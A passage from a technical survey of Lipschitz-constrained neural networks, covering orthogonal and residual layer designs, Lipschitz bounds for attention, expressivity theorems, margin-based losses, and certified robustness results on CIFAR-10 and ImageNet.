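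With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose constant is exactly 1. The general rule for residual blocks, which adds the constants of the two branches, would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. CPL has a tighter bound because the subtracted term can only reduce or reverse a change in the input. This bound depends on the estimate of ‖W‖₂, which implementations compute by power iteration. If that estimate is 3% too low, the true constant can be as high as 1.13, whereas the same error in spectral normalization gives 1.03.

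Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive these layers from one condition. If T is a diagonal matrix such that T − PᵀP has no negative eigenvalue, then the matrix PT^(−1/2) has norm at most 1, and the residual layer x − 2PT⁻¹σ(Pᵀx + b) has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖P‖₂² gives spectral normalization and CPL. Setting the diagonal entries to AOL's row sums gives AOL and a new residual layer, SLL, which also learns a positive weight for each unit. SLL has the same residual form as CPL but does not need power iteration.

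### Updates that stay orthogonal

A gradient step normally turns an orthogonal matrix W into one that is not orthogonal. LipNeXt avoids this by multiplying instead of adding. If G is the gradient of the loss, the matrix A = −(η/2)(WᵀG − GᵀW) is skew-symmetric for any step size η, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The update

W ← W exp(A)

then gives another orthogonal matrix. No formula sits between the stored parameters and the weights, so the forward pass uses W directly.

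Because the steps are small, Hu and colleagues can truncate the series, keeping only I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. In a plane that exp(A) would rotate by an angle λ, this approximation multiplies lengths by √(1 + λ⁴/4), which is at most 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷ for such a small A. The factor is always above 1, so the errors accumulate, and ten thousand such steps in the same plane could stretch it by 0.2%. Hu and colleagues therefore compute the singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch and reset every singular value to 1. Each update requires at most five extra matrix multiplications.

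Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution kernels. LipNeXt uses only square matrices and shifts, in blocks of the form

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here R and M are the orthogonal mixing matrices, S is the pixel shift, and p is a learned value for each position. The activation σ takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. R determines which combinations of channels S moves; without S, R and Rᵀ would cancel. RᵀSR is an orthogonal convolution whose plus-shaped filter covers a pixel and its four neighbours. LipNeXt is convolution-free only in that it never computes this filter. BCOP also builds its filters by shifting part of the channel space.

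Avoiding Fourier transforms makes training faster. On eight H100 GPUs, one pass over ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit precision, while the complex numbers in BRO's Fourier transforms need higher precision. This efficiency allowed Hu and colleagues to train models of up to 2 billion parameters, which improved certified accuracy.

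### Memory and speed

Prach and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in the same convolutional network, with MaxMin activations and no batch normalization. The table shows how many passes over CIFAR-10 the network completed with each layer in two hours on one A100 card. BCOP has fewer parameters than the column headings indicate.

| Layer | 1.6 million parameters | 25 million | 100 million | Work at inference |
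|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 836 | 522 | 194 | Two convolutions |
| AOL | 837 | 367 | 83 | One convolution |
| SLL | 735 | 353 | 79 | Two convolutions |
| SOC | 371 | 201 | 77 | Repeated convolutions |
| BCOP | 127 | 94 | 24 | One convolution |
| Cayley | 356 | 70 | 17 | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 222 | 11 | Out of memory | Fourier transforms |

The computation for a convolution grows as c², where c is the number of channels, so doubling c makes it about four times as large. AOL, SLL, BCOP, Cayley and LOT also have terms in c³, which grow eightfold. For Cayley and LOT, these terms are proportional to the number of pixels as well. CPL and SOC have no c³ term and slow down least. LOT's largest model did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

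Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC when computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference must be fast. They found no sign of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL or SLL, which can shrink distances, although this risk is a standard argument for exact orthogonality. Layers with a built-in residual connection generally did better, including SOC, whose series starts with x itself.

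A layer's code can fail to be 1-Lipschitz even when its formula is correct. In a 1-Lipschitz layer, the average squared distance of a batch of activations from their mean cannot increase. The appendix to the comparison reports that it did increase in the published implementation of ECO, another method for orthogonal convolutions, and power iteration confirmed that individual layers had constants other than 1. Checking this distance takes little compute, but a layer can pass the check without being 1-Lipschitz, because the batch may not contain the directions that the layer stretches most.

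### Attention

None of these constructions applies directly to self-attention, which replaces each token (a vector that represents, for example, a word or an image patch) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to the exponential of their dot product after each is multiplied by a learned matrix. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) trace the lack of a finite Lipschitz constant to tokens at zero. If token x_i is zero, all its dot products are zero, so its output is the equally weighted average of all tokens. A small change in x_i then shifts weight between tokens that may be arbitrarily far apart, so there is no bound on how much the output can change relative to x_i.

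An example with three one-dimensional tokens shows that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Let the tokens be 0, t and −t, with all learned matrices equal to 1. The output for the first token is 0, and moving that token changes its output at the rate 2t²/3 + 1/3, where 2t²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without bound as t increases.

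Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, −‖x_i W_Q − x_j W_K‖², where W_Q and W_K are the learned query and key matrices. In the example, distant tokens now receive exponentially small weights, and the rate never exceeds 1.65 for any t. Their proof requires W_Q = W_K. A token's distance to itself is then zero, so only nearby tokens can receive a weight close to the one it gives itself. With W_Q = 1 and W_K = −1, a token at t is equally far from itself and from a token at −3t, and the rate again grows without limit. Even with equal matrices, Kim and colleagues' bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

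The example also shows why ordinary attention still has a finite local constant. If all three tokens lie between −R and R, their variance is at most R², so the rate for the token at zero is at most R² + 1. Transformers use layer normalization to keep activations at a fixed scale, but this only partly solves the problem. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of a token's coordinates, so its own sensitivity grows without bound as that deviation approaches zero.

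### Transformers with enforced constants

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalization and limited the weights throughout training. They kept dot-product attention but divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of √d. With this change and a further factor of 1/3, attention has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if the tokens and weights have norm at most 1. A token's norm here is the root mean square of its coordinates, and the distance between two sequences is the largest norm of the difference between their tokens at any position. In a network with N layers, each residual connection computes ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)block(x), which also has constant at most 1 if the block does.

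To limit the weights, they apply a correction after every update. It works best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm, at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay then becomes a strict limit. If ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ before a step, then afterwards

‖W‖ ≤ (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ.

AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such limit on its updates. Newhouse and colleagues also propose a soft cap, which replaces each singular value σ with τ + ατ³, where τ = σ − ασ³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, but a singular value of 0.1 changes by less than a millionth. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for an AdamW network with the same accuracy of about 45%. The Muon network also lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

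A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, versus 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. The same approach required far larger bounds for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The table includes LipsFormer, an earlier transformer design by Qi and colleagues that does not limit the weights during training.

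| Model | Largest norm allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer | No limit | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalization, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | No limit | None | 39.4% |

Most of the exponent in 10²⁶⁴ must come from attention. A fully connected block with two matrices of norm 16 has constant at most 256, so with its residual connection it multiplies the bound by at most 1 + 255/N. Over N layers, these factors multiply to less than e²⁵⁵, or about 10¹¹¹. The bound for attention also depends on the limit on activation size, which grows from layer to layer.

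A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify robustness. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that it is very loose because the largest activation they observed in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, although small activations do not prove low sensitivity. The small activations may explain why the models with limited weights trained stably without layer normalization, whereas the same architecture without weight limits diverged. Brau and colleagues likewise consider these methods more useful for stabilizing training than for certification, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

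## What a network with a fixed constant can represent

Limiting every layer's norm to 1 may rule out some functions whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For example, no ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can compute |x| exactly.

### Why ReLU layers lose slope

Anil and colleagues prove this by following the gradient through the layers. For a network with one output, the Jacobian formula becomes wD_{K−1}W_{K−1} … D_1W_1, where w is the last row of weights and the D_k are the on/off matrices. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no factor may shorten the gradient. D_{K−1} sets to zero the entries of w whose units are off. Since w has length at most 1, the result has length 1 only if those entries were already zero. Every unit that affects the output must therefore be on at almost every input, so the last ReLU layer does nothing. The linear layers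 on either side of it merge into one, and the argument repeats until the whole network is linear and therefore cannot compute |x|. The same proof covers the sigmoid, tanh and every other non-decreasing activation with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

A network with one hidden layer falls well short of representing |x|. If u_i and v_i are the weights into and out of unit i, the network's slope is the sum of u_i v_i over the active units. This slope can change by at most Σ|u_i v_i| ≤ ‖u‖₂‖v‖₂ ≤ 1 between any two inputs. The slope of |x| changes by 2, so the closest shape the network can produce is |x|/2.

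Anil and colleagues also observed this conflict in training. When they trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network's largest Jacobian norm on the training images was only about 8. Under the tightest limits, about 10% of the ReLU units were active for every image, so they added no nonlinearity.

### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin uses groups of two, and FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only reorders the coordinates, so it preserves the length of any change to the input that is too small to alter their order. A larger change can shrink, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) become the same pair, but sorting never moves two inputs further apart.

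A network with MaxMin activations can compute |x| exactly using weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|.

To show that sorting networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function, Anil and colleagues adapt the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. Take a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region, and suppose that it has two properties:

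- The pointwise maximum and minimum of any two members also belong to the set.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member takes those values there.

Then the set contains functions arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function g. To see why, fix ε > 0 and a point x and, for each y, choose a member that equals g at both x and y. Near y, this member is greater than g − ε. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding members is greater than g − ε everywhere and still equals g at x. Near x, this maximum is also less than g + ε. The minimum of finitely many such maxima, for different points x, is within ε of g everywhere.

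A linear function can take the two required values. Running two networks side by side, sorting their two outputs and keeping one gives their maximum or minimum. The theorem limits row sums in every layer after the first because placing one weight matrix above another does not increase the largest row sum, but can increase the spectral norm by a factor of up to √2. The limit on the first layer depends on the distance used between inputs, and for Euclidean distance each row must have length at most 1. Anil and colleagues left open whether the result also holds with spectral norms, which they found easier to train with.

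Their construction can require many layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) shows that three linear layers with two FullSorts between them are enough in largest-coordinate distance. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of linear functions, so the first sort can find the maxima and the second can find their minimum. The printed proof fits two given values with a linear function whose Lipschitz constant in this distance can exceed 1. This can be fixed by using a linear function of only the coordinate in which the two points differ most. The paper's experiments suggest that a single sort is not enough, but it does not prove this.

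### Residual networks and vector outputs

A residual layer with ReLU activations can sort two numbers. With W = (−1, 1), b = 0 and σ = ReLU, the CPL formula x − (2/‖W‖₂²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b) gives (x_1 + r, x_2 − r), where r = ReLU(x_2 − x_1). This is the larger input followed by the smaller. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate every scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance.

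The first theorem requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz and does not limit the norm of the initial linear layer, so it doesn't cover practical versions that limit this layer too. A second theorem gives explicit limits for every layer and needs only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs. The network uses d of these units to carry a copy of the input, from which it computes one linear piece at a time, and the other three to hold the intermediate maxima and minima.

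The argument does not extend to vector outputs in Euclidean distance, because the maximum of two vectors is not always one of them. Approximating each coordinate separately with a 1-Lipschitz function only guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most √m for m outputs. Murari and colleagues' networks can approximate vector functions but are not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the vector case as unknown.

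Goujon (2026) settled the question a month later in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*. Plain ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with any number of outputs on a closed and bounded region. Goujon developed the proof with help from a large language model and verified it in Lean.

For |x|, the construction amounts to folding a line in small steps. Put the input on the horizontal axis of a plane, as (x, 0), and let θ = 90°/J. The first step folds the axis into a V whose arms rise at angle θ, by moving each point to the nearest point on its arm. This shortens its distance from the origin by a factor of cos θ. The next step raises the arms to 2θ, and so on. After J steps both arms are vertical, and the height of each point is

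(cos θ)^J · |x|.

Each fold consists of two projections onto half-planes. A projection rotates the plane, applies a ReLU to one coordinate and rotates back. The other coordinate also passes through a ReLU, but a bias keeps it positive. The last fold only needs to output the height, so the network has 2(J − 1) ReLU layers of two units each. The slope is 0.65 for J = 3, 0.88 for J = 10 and 0.988 for J = 100 (198 layers). It approaches 1 but never reaches it, which is consistent with Anil and colleagues' proof.

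For other functions, Goujon takes a finite sample of inputs and moves them from (x, 0) to (0, f(x)) along the same kind of path, using many half-space projections per step. Because the network and the target are both 1-Lipschitz, they agree closely everywhere if they agree closely on a dense sample. The theorem does not limit the width or depth.

It also answers Anil and colleagues' open question. The larger output of MaxMin on (x, 0) is ReLU(x), so one can rewrite any of these ReLU networks as a MaxMin network without increasing any spectral norm.

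### Largest-coordinate distance

Folding depends on rotations, but when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, the only linear maps from a space to itself that preserve it are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. With this distance, ReLU networks whose layers each have norm at most 1 cannot even approximate |x|.

Huster and colleagues prove a limit on how much a network's slope can vary. The limit applies to the sum of all changes in a function's slope along a line plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total is 2 for x and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. Applying a ReLU never increases it, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the correspondingly weighted sum of their totals. A network with a product bound of k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so |x| needs k to be at least 2. With k = 1, the largest error in approximating |x| between −1 and 1 is at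 least ¼, which |x|/2 + ¼ achieves. A sine wave needs a larger k, because each extra period adds 4 to the total.

Huster and colleagues extended this limit to Euclidean distance using the false inequality between spectral norms and row sums noted earlier. Goujon's construction is a counterexample. With J = 3, its slopes of −0.65 and 0.65 give a total of 2.6, which exceeds the supposed limit of 2 even though every spectral norm is at most 1.

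Zhang and colleagues show that no activation that acts on each unit separately solves the problem. They consider inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any two distinct inputs of this kind are at distance 1, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier based on the nearest example can certify a radius of ½ for any labels. Standard layers cannot achieve this radius even for the logical OR, which is 1 if any coordinate is 1.

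The network has to separate the origin from each of the d points e_1, …, e_d, where e_i has coordinate i equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. When the input moves from the origin to e_i, a unit in the first layer changes by at most |w_i|, the absolute value of its weight on coordinate i. Summed over all i, these changes are at most 1, because the unit's absolute weights sum to at most 1. The same limit holds in later layers, since their absolute row sums are also at most 1 and the activation cannot enlarge a change. The difference between the two class scores therefore changes by at most 2 summed over all i, and so by at most 2/d for some e_i. This difference must change sign between the origin and that e_i, so the margin at one of the two points is at most 1/d. The certified radius there is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

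The same reasoning shows that any approximation of the maximum of d coordinates between 0 and 1 must have an error of at least ½ − 1/(2d) somewhere. The constant function ½ has a maximum error of ½, which is hardly worse when d is large. The absolute value activation preserves the length of gradients but is subject to the same limit, so preserving gradients is not enough to avoid the limit in this distance.

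Sorting avoids the limit, but MaxMin compares only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with ten layers or fewer cannot approximate the maximum of 784 pixels, however wide it is. The network's depth must grow in proportion to d for it to represent every true-or-false function of d inputs. For these functions, a MaxMin network reduces to a circuit of gates with at most two inputs each, and most such functions need exponentially many gates.

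Their architecture, SortNet, sorts all the inputs to each unit:

output = w · sort(σ(x + b)), with Σ|w_i| ≤ 1.

Each SortNet unit has its own vector of biases. SortNet includes an earlier design, the ℓ∞-distance network, as a special case. Units in that network compute ‖x − w‖_∞ + b. If every entry of w is −c and b = −c, for a large enough c, the unit returns the largest coordinate of x. Two layers of these units can represent every Boolean function.

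Sorting at every unit would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fix the weights at w_i = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. They then drop each non-negative value with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The i-th largest value is the maximum if it survives and the i − 1 larger ones do not. This happens with probability w_i, so the random maximum equals the weighted sum on average, and training needs no sorting.

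SortNet had a certified robust accuracy of 93.4% on MNIST at radius 0.3, whereas a GroupSort network's was trivial. This is consistent with the theory, although the networks also differed in size and training.

### Decision boundaries and the loss

A classifier doesn't need to match the slope of any particular function. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) points out that limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out any decision boundary, because rescaling the scores changes the margins but not the predictions, as in the AlexNet example. One can do this in a ReLU network by rescaling the weights and biases layer by layer until every norm is at most 1.

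For two classes, the best score for a given boundary is the signed distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value is the exact distance an attacker must cover. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss determines whether training favours accuracy or large margins. For a score f and a label y of 1 or −1, the cross-entropy loss is

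log(1 + e^(−τyf)),

where τ is a parameter called the temperature. An unconstrained network can make τ irrelevant by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

Suppose 60% of class A lies at 0 and 40% at 10, while 40% of class B lies at 1 and 60% at 11. A score that alternates between ½ and −½ at these four points classifies everything correctly, with a certified radius of ½. The score 5.5 − x gets only 60% right, but each correct answer has a radius of 5.5. Its average margin, counting wrong answers as negative, is 1.5 instead of 0.5. For small τ the loss is close to log 2 − τyf/2, so minimizing it maximizes the average margin and favors 5.5 − x. For large τ, errors and very small margins dominate the loss, which favors the alternating score. The loss therefore determines which trade-off between accuracy and margin is reached, but only among those that the positions of the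 classes allow.

Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the constraint did not prevent it from memorizing the labels. A small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they tuned the loss. Across their settings, higher accuracy came with lower robustness.

### What training finds

Representation theorems do not guarantee that training will find a suitable network. Anil and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks with limited spectral norms on cones of slope 1 in many dimensions. In this test, a perfect cone scores 1.

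| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Goujon's theorem implies that all three activations can get arbitrarily close to 1 with enough layers and units. But ReLU networks fell far short at these depths, and four more layers helped little. MaxMin can reproduce FullSort exactly by repeatedly swapping pairs, but this takes extra layers. The table therefore does not show whether a shallow network fell short because it cannot represent a better solution or because training failed to find one.

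On the same task, networks whose weights were limited by Björck iteration learned faster and approximated the cones better than networks that used spectral normalization, and the gap widened with the number of inputs. Spectral normalization permits every orthogonal matrix that Björck iteration can produce, so its worse result must come from training rather than from what the networks can represent.

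Huster and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they penalized the product bound of MNIST classifiers. Certified radii were about as small on the training images as on new ones, and neither larger networks nor longer training noticeably improved them. These networks were underfitting, because the classes are far enough apart that some Lipschitz function could certify much larger radii on the training images.

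## How accurate and how robust certified networks are

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at radius ε when the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin of more than √2ε. At ε = 36/255, the smallest radius that most papers report, the required margin is about 0.2. Fixing the Lipschitz constant does not produce such a margin, so it has to come from the training loss.

### Losses that produce margins

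Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The hinge loss, max(0, √2ε − M), falls to zero once the network classifies the image correctly and certifies it at radius ε, and the image then has no influence on training.

Offset cross-entropy is a smoother version that adds a temperature t to Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin training. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all scores by t before computing the usual cross-entropy. With two classes and a final multiplication by t, this gives

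t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches 0, the formula becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M). A large t makes training favour a large average margin, as does a small value of τ, the factor by which Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores. Accordingly, Brau and colleagues associate higher temperatures with better certified accuracy at large radii and worse clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

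GloRo, the method behind Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's globally robust networks, adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus an offset of √2εL. This class has the highest score exactly when the network cannot certify the image at ε, so training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including "abstain", directly trains the network for certification. With L = 1, ε = 36/255 and scores of 1.0 and 0.7, the abstain class scores 0.9 and the answer is certified. If the runner-up scores 0.85, the abstain class scores 1.05 and the answer is not certified. EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, adapts the offset to each image's closest rival class.

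Another approach subtracts γM from the loss whenever M is positive. The reward per unit of margin never shrinks, so images with large margins keep pulling on the network as strongly as doubtful ones. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, replace this term with

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the correct class's probability after applying an offset ξ and a temperature T. Their defaults are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β is then 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2, so training concentrates on images with small margins.

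In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified robust accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. The loss had less effect on the larger version of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers, where it changed no CIFAR-10 result by more than 0.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, it raised certified robust accuracy at 108/255 by 2.1 points.

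### Temperature and the choice of L

Rescaling a trained network's scores, for example by dividing them by a temperature, leaves the certified radius unchanged, but changing the scale before training gives a different network. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the Lipschitz constant L. At L = 1, clean accuracy was 63.1% and certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 55.9%. At L = 4, both were higher, 78.2% and 62.1%. At L = 128, clean accuracy reached 88.6%, but certified robust accuracy fell to 0.8%.

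LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, chooses L by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example when 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the temperature T that best calibrates the scores on held-out images and divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its limit L decreases. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L always settled near 35.

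The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and an average calibration error of 0.8 points, compared with 23 points at L = 1. But its certified robust accuracy was only 34.5%, and a second table in the paper lists 25.8% for the same L. With an offset of 3 in the loss, clean accuracy was 76.9% and certified robust accuracy was 63.1%, about the same trade-off as at L = 4. LiST therefore avoids a search over L and gives trustworthy confidence scores, but the L that gives the best calibration does not give the highest certified robust accuracy.

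### How visible the perturbations are

A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 grey levels, or 36² = 1,296 values by one level each. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all of them changes each by 0.65 grey levels, and one of length 108/255 changes each by about 2, neither of which would be visible.

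A radius of 1 is about seven times 36/255, but an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 1 spread evenly over them again alters each by only 0.66 grey levels. A change of length 1 concentrated on one pixel cannot turn it from black to white, which requires a length of √3 ≈ 1.73. These certificates cover changes that are faint or confined to a tiny area, but they do not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign.

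### Results from Cayley layers to LipNeXt

The table combines results from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. LiResNet is an earlier residual network from Hu's group that uses power iteration to control its Lipschitz constant. All accuracies are percentages, and the last four columns give certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii. Two ImageNet networks appear twice because Hu and colleagues trained separate versions for radius 1.

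| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | – |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | – |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | – |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | – |
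| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| Cayley layers in LiResNet | 68 million | Yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 | – |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
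| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | |
| LiResNet | 98 million | No | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 | – |
| LiResNet, trained for radius 1 | 51 million | No | 18.8 | – | – | – | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
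| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | No | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

For networks trained without generated images, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years. The type of layer explains little of this gain. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture, with the same loss and generated images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers, which had reached 61.4% in their original network, were within a point of the best. The ranking of networks depends on the radius. Among those trained without generated images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, although it has the lowest clean accuracy.

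On ImageNet, LipNeXt is 8 points ahead of a LiResNet at radius 1, but the LiResNet has only about one-fortieth as many parameters. No BRONet result is available at that radius. At radius 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images. Preparing LipNeXt for the larger radius also lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points.

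These percentages are calculated as if the networks used exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples in which rounding inside the network invalidates certificates from a formally verified certifier.

### How much the certificates miss

Certified robust accuracy can underestimate a network's robustness. Lai and colleagues attacked a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, they certified 69.9% of the images as correct and stable, and the network classified 76.1% correctly under attack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so 22% of the images withstood the attack but were not certified, and whether the network is robust on them is unknown.

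Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial describes no certified architecture newer than LipNeXt, but proof methods have continued to improve. In November 2026, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reported verified accuracies 2% to 11.5% higher than those of SDP-CROWN, an earlier verifier, on networks trained with Lipschitz regularization. Such verifiers require more computation per image than the margin certificate.

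### Smoothing and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing reaches much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at radius 1 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of test images in 2019, and Salman and colleagues reached 45% the same year, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4% in 2026. The smoothing figures come from samples of 500 images, but the sampling error of about 2 points is far smaller than the difference. LipNeXt has roughly half the certified accuracy, but its certificate is deterministic and takes far less computation per image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the two approaches as the current leaders for Euclidean perturbations and mentions a recent hybrid of them.

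Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, gives no proof of robustness. According to Brau and colleagues, the best such model on CIFAR-10, trained on 300 million generated images, has a robust accuracy of 74% against attacks that can change every colour value by up to 8 grey levels. This figure is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, which is for attacks of Euclidean length up to 36/255. Neither set of attacks includes the other, because changing every value by 8 levels has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255, while an attack of length 36/255 can change a single value by 36 levels.

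When Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet with changes of up to 8 grey levels, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues' *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a certified robust accuracy of 41.8% against the same changes for SortNet, which was designed for largest-coordinate distance. Proving robustness in this norm therefore still involves a large loss of accuracy.

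Chiron and colleagues compared their most robust LiST network with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 was more accurate both on clean images (87.0% against 76.9%) and under AutoAttack at Euclidean radius 0.5 (61.9% against 53.0%), but only the LiST network has a robustness guarantee.

Adversarial training also falls short of human performance. Brau and colleagues cite a forecast that raising the 74% to its expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the current model.

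### What larger networks add

Hu and colleagues tested how LipNeXt scales on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Depth helped less: at a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised this accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%. With a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

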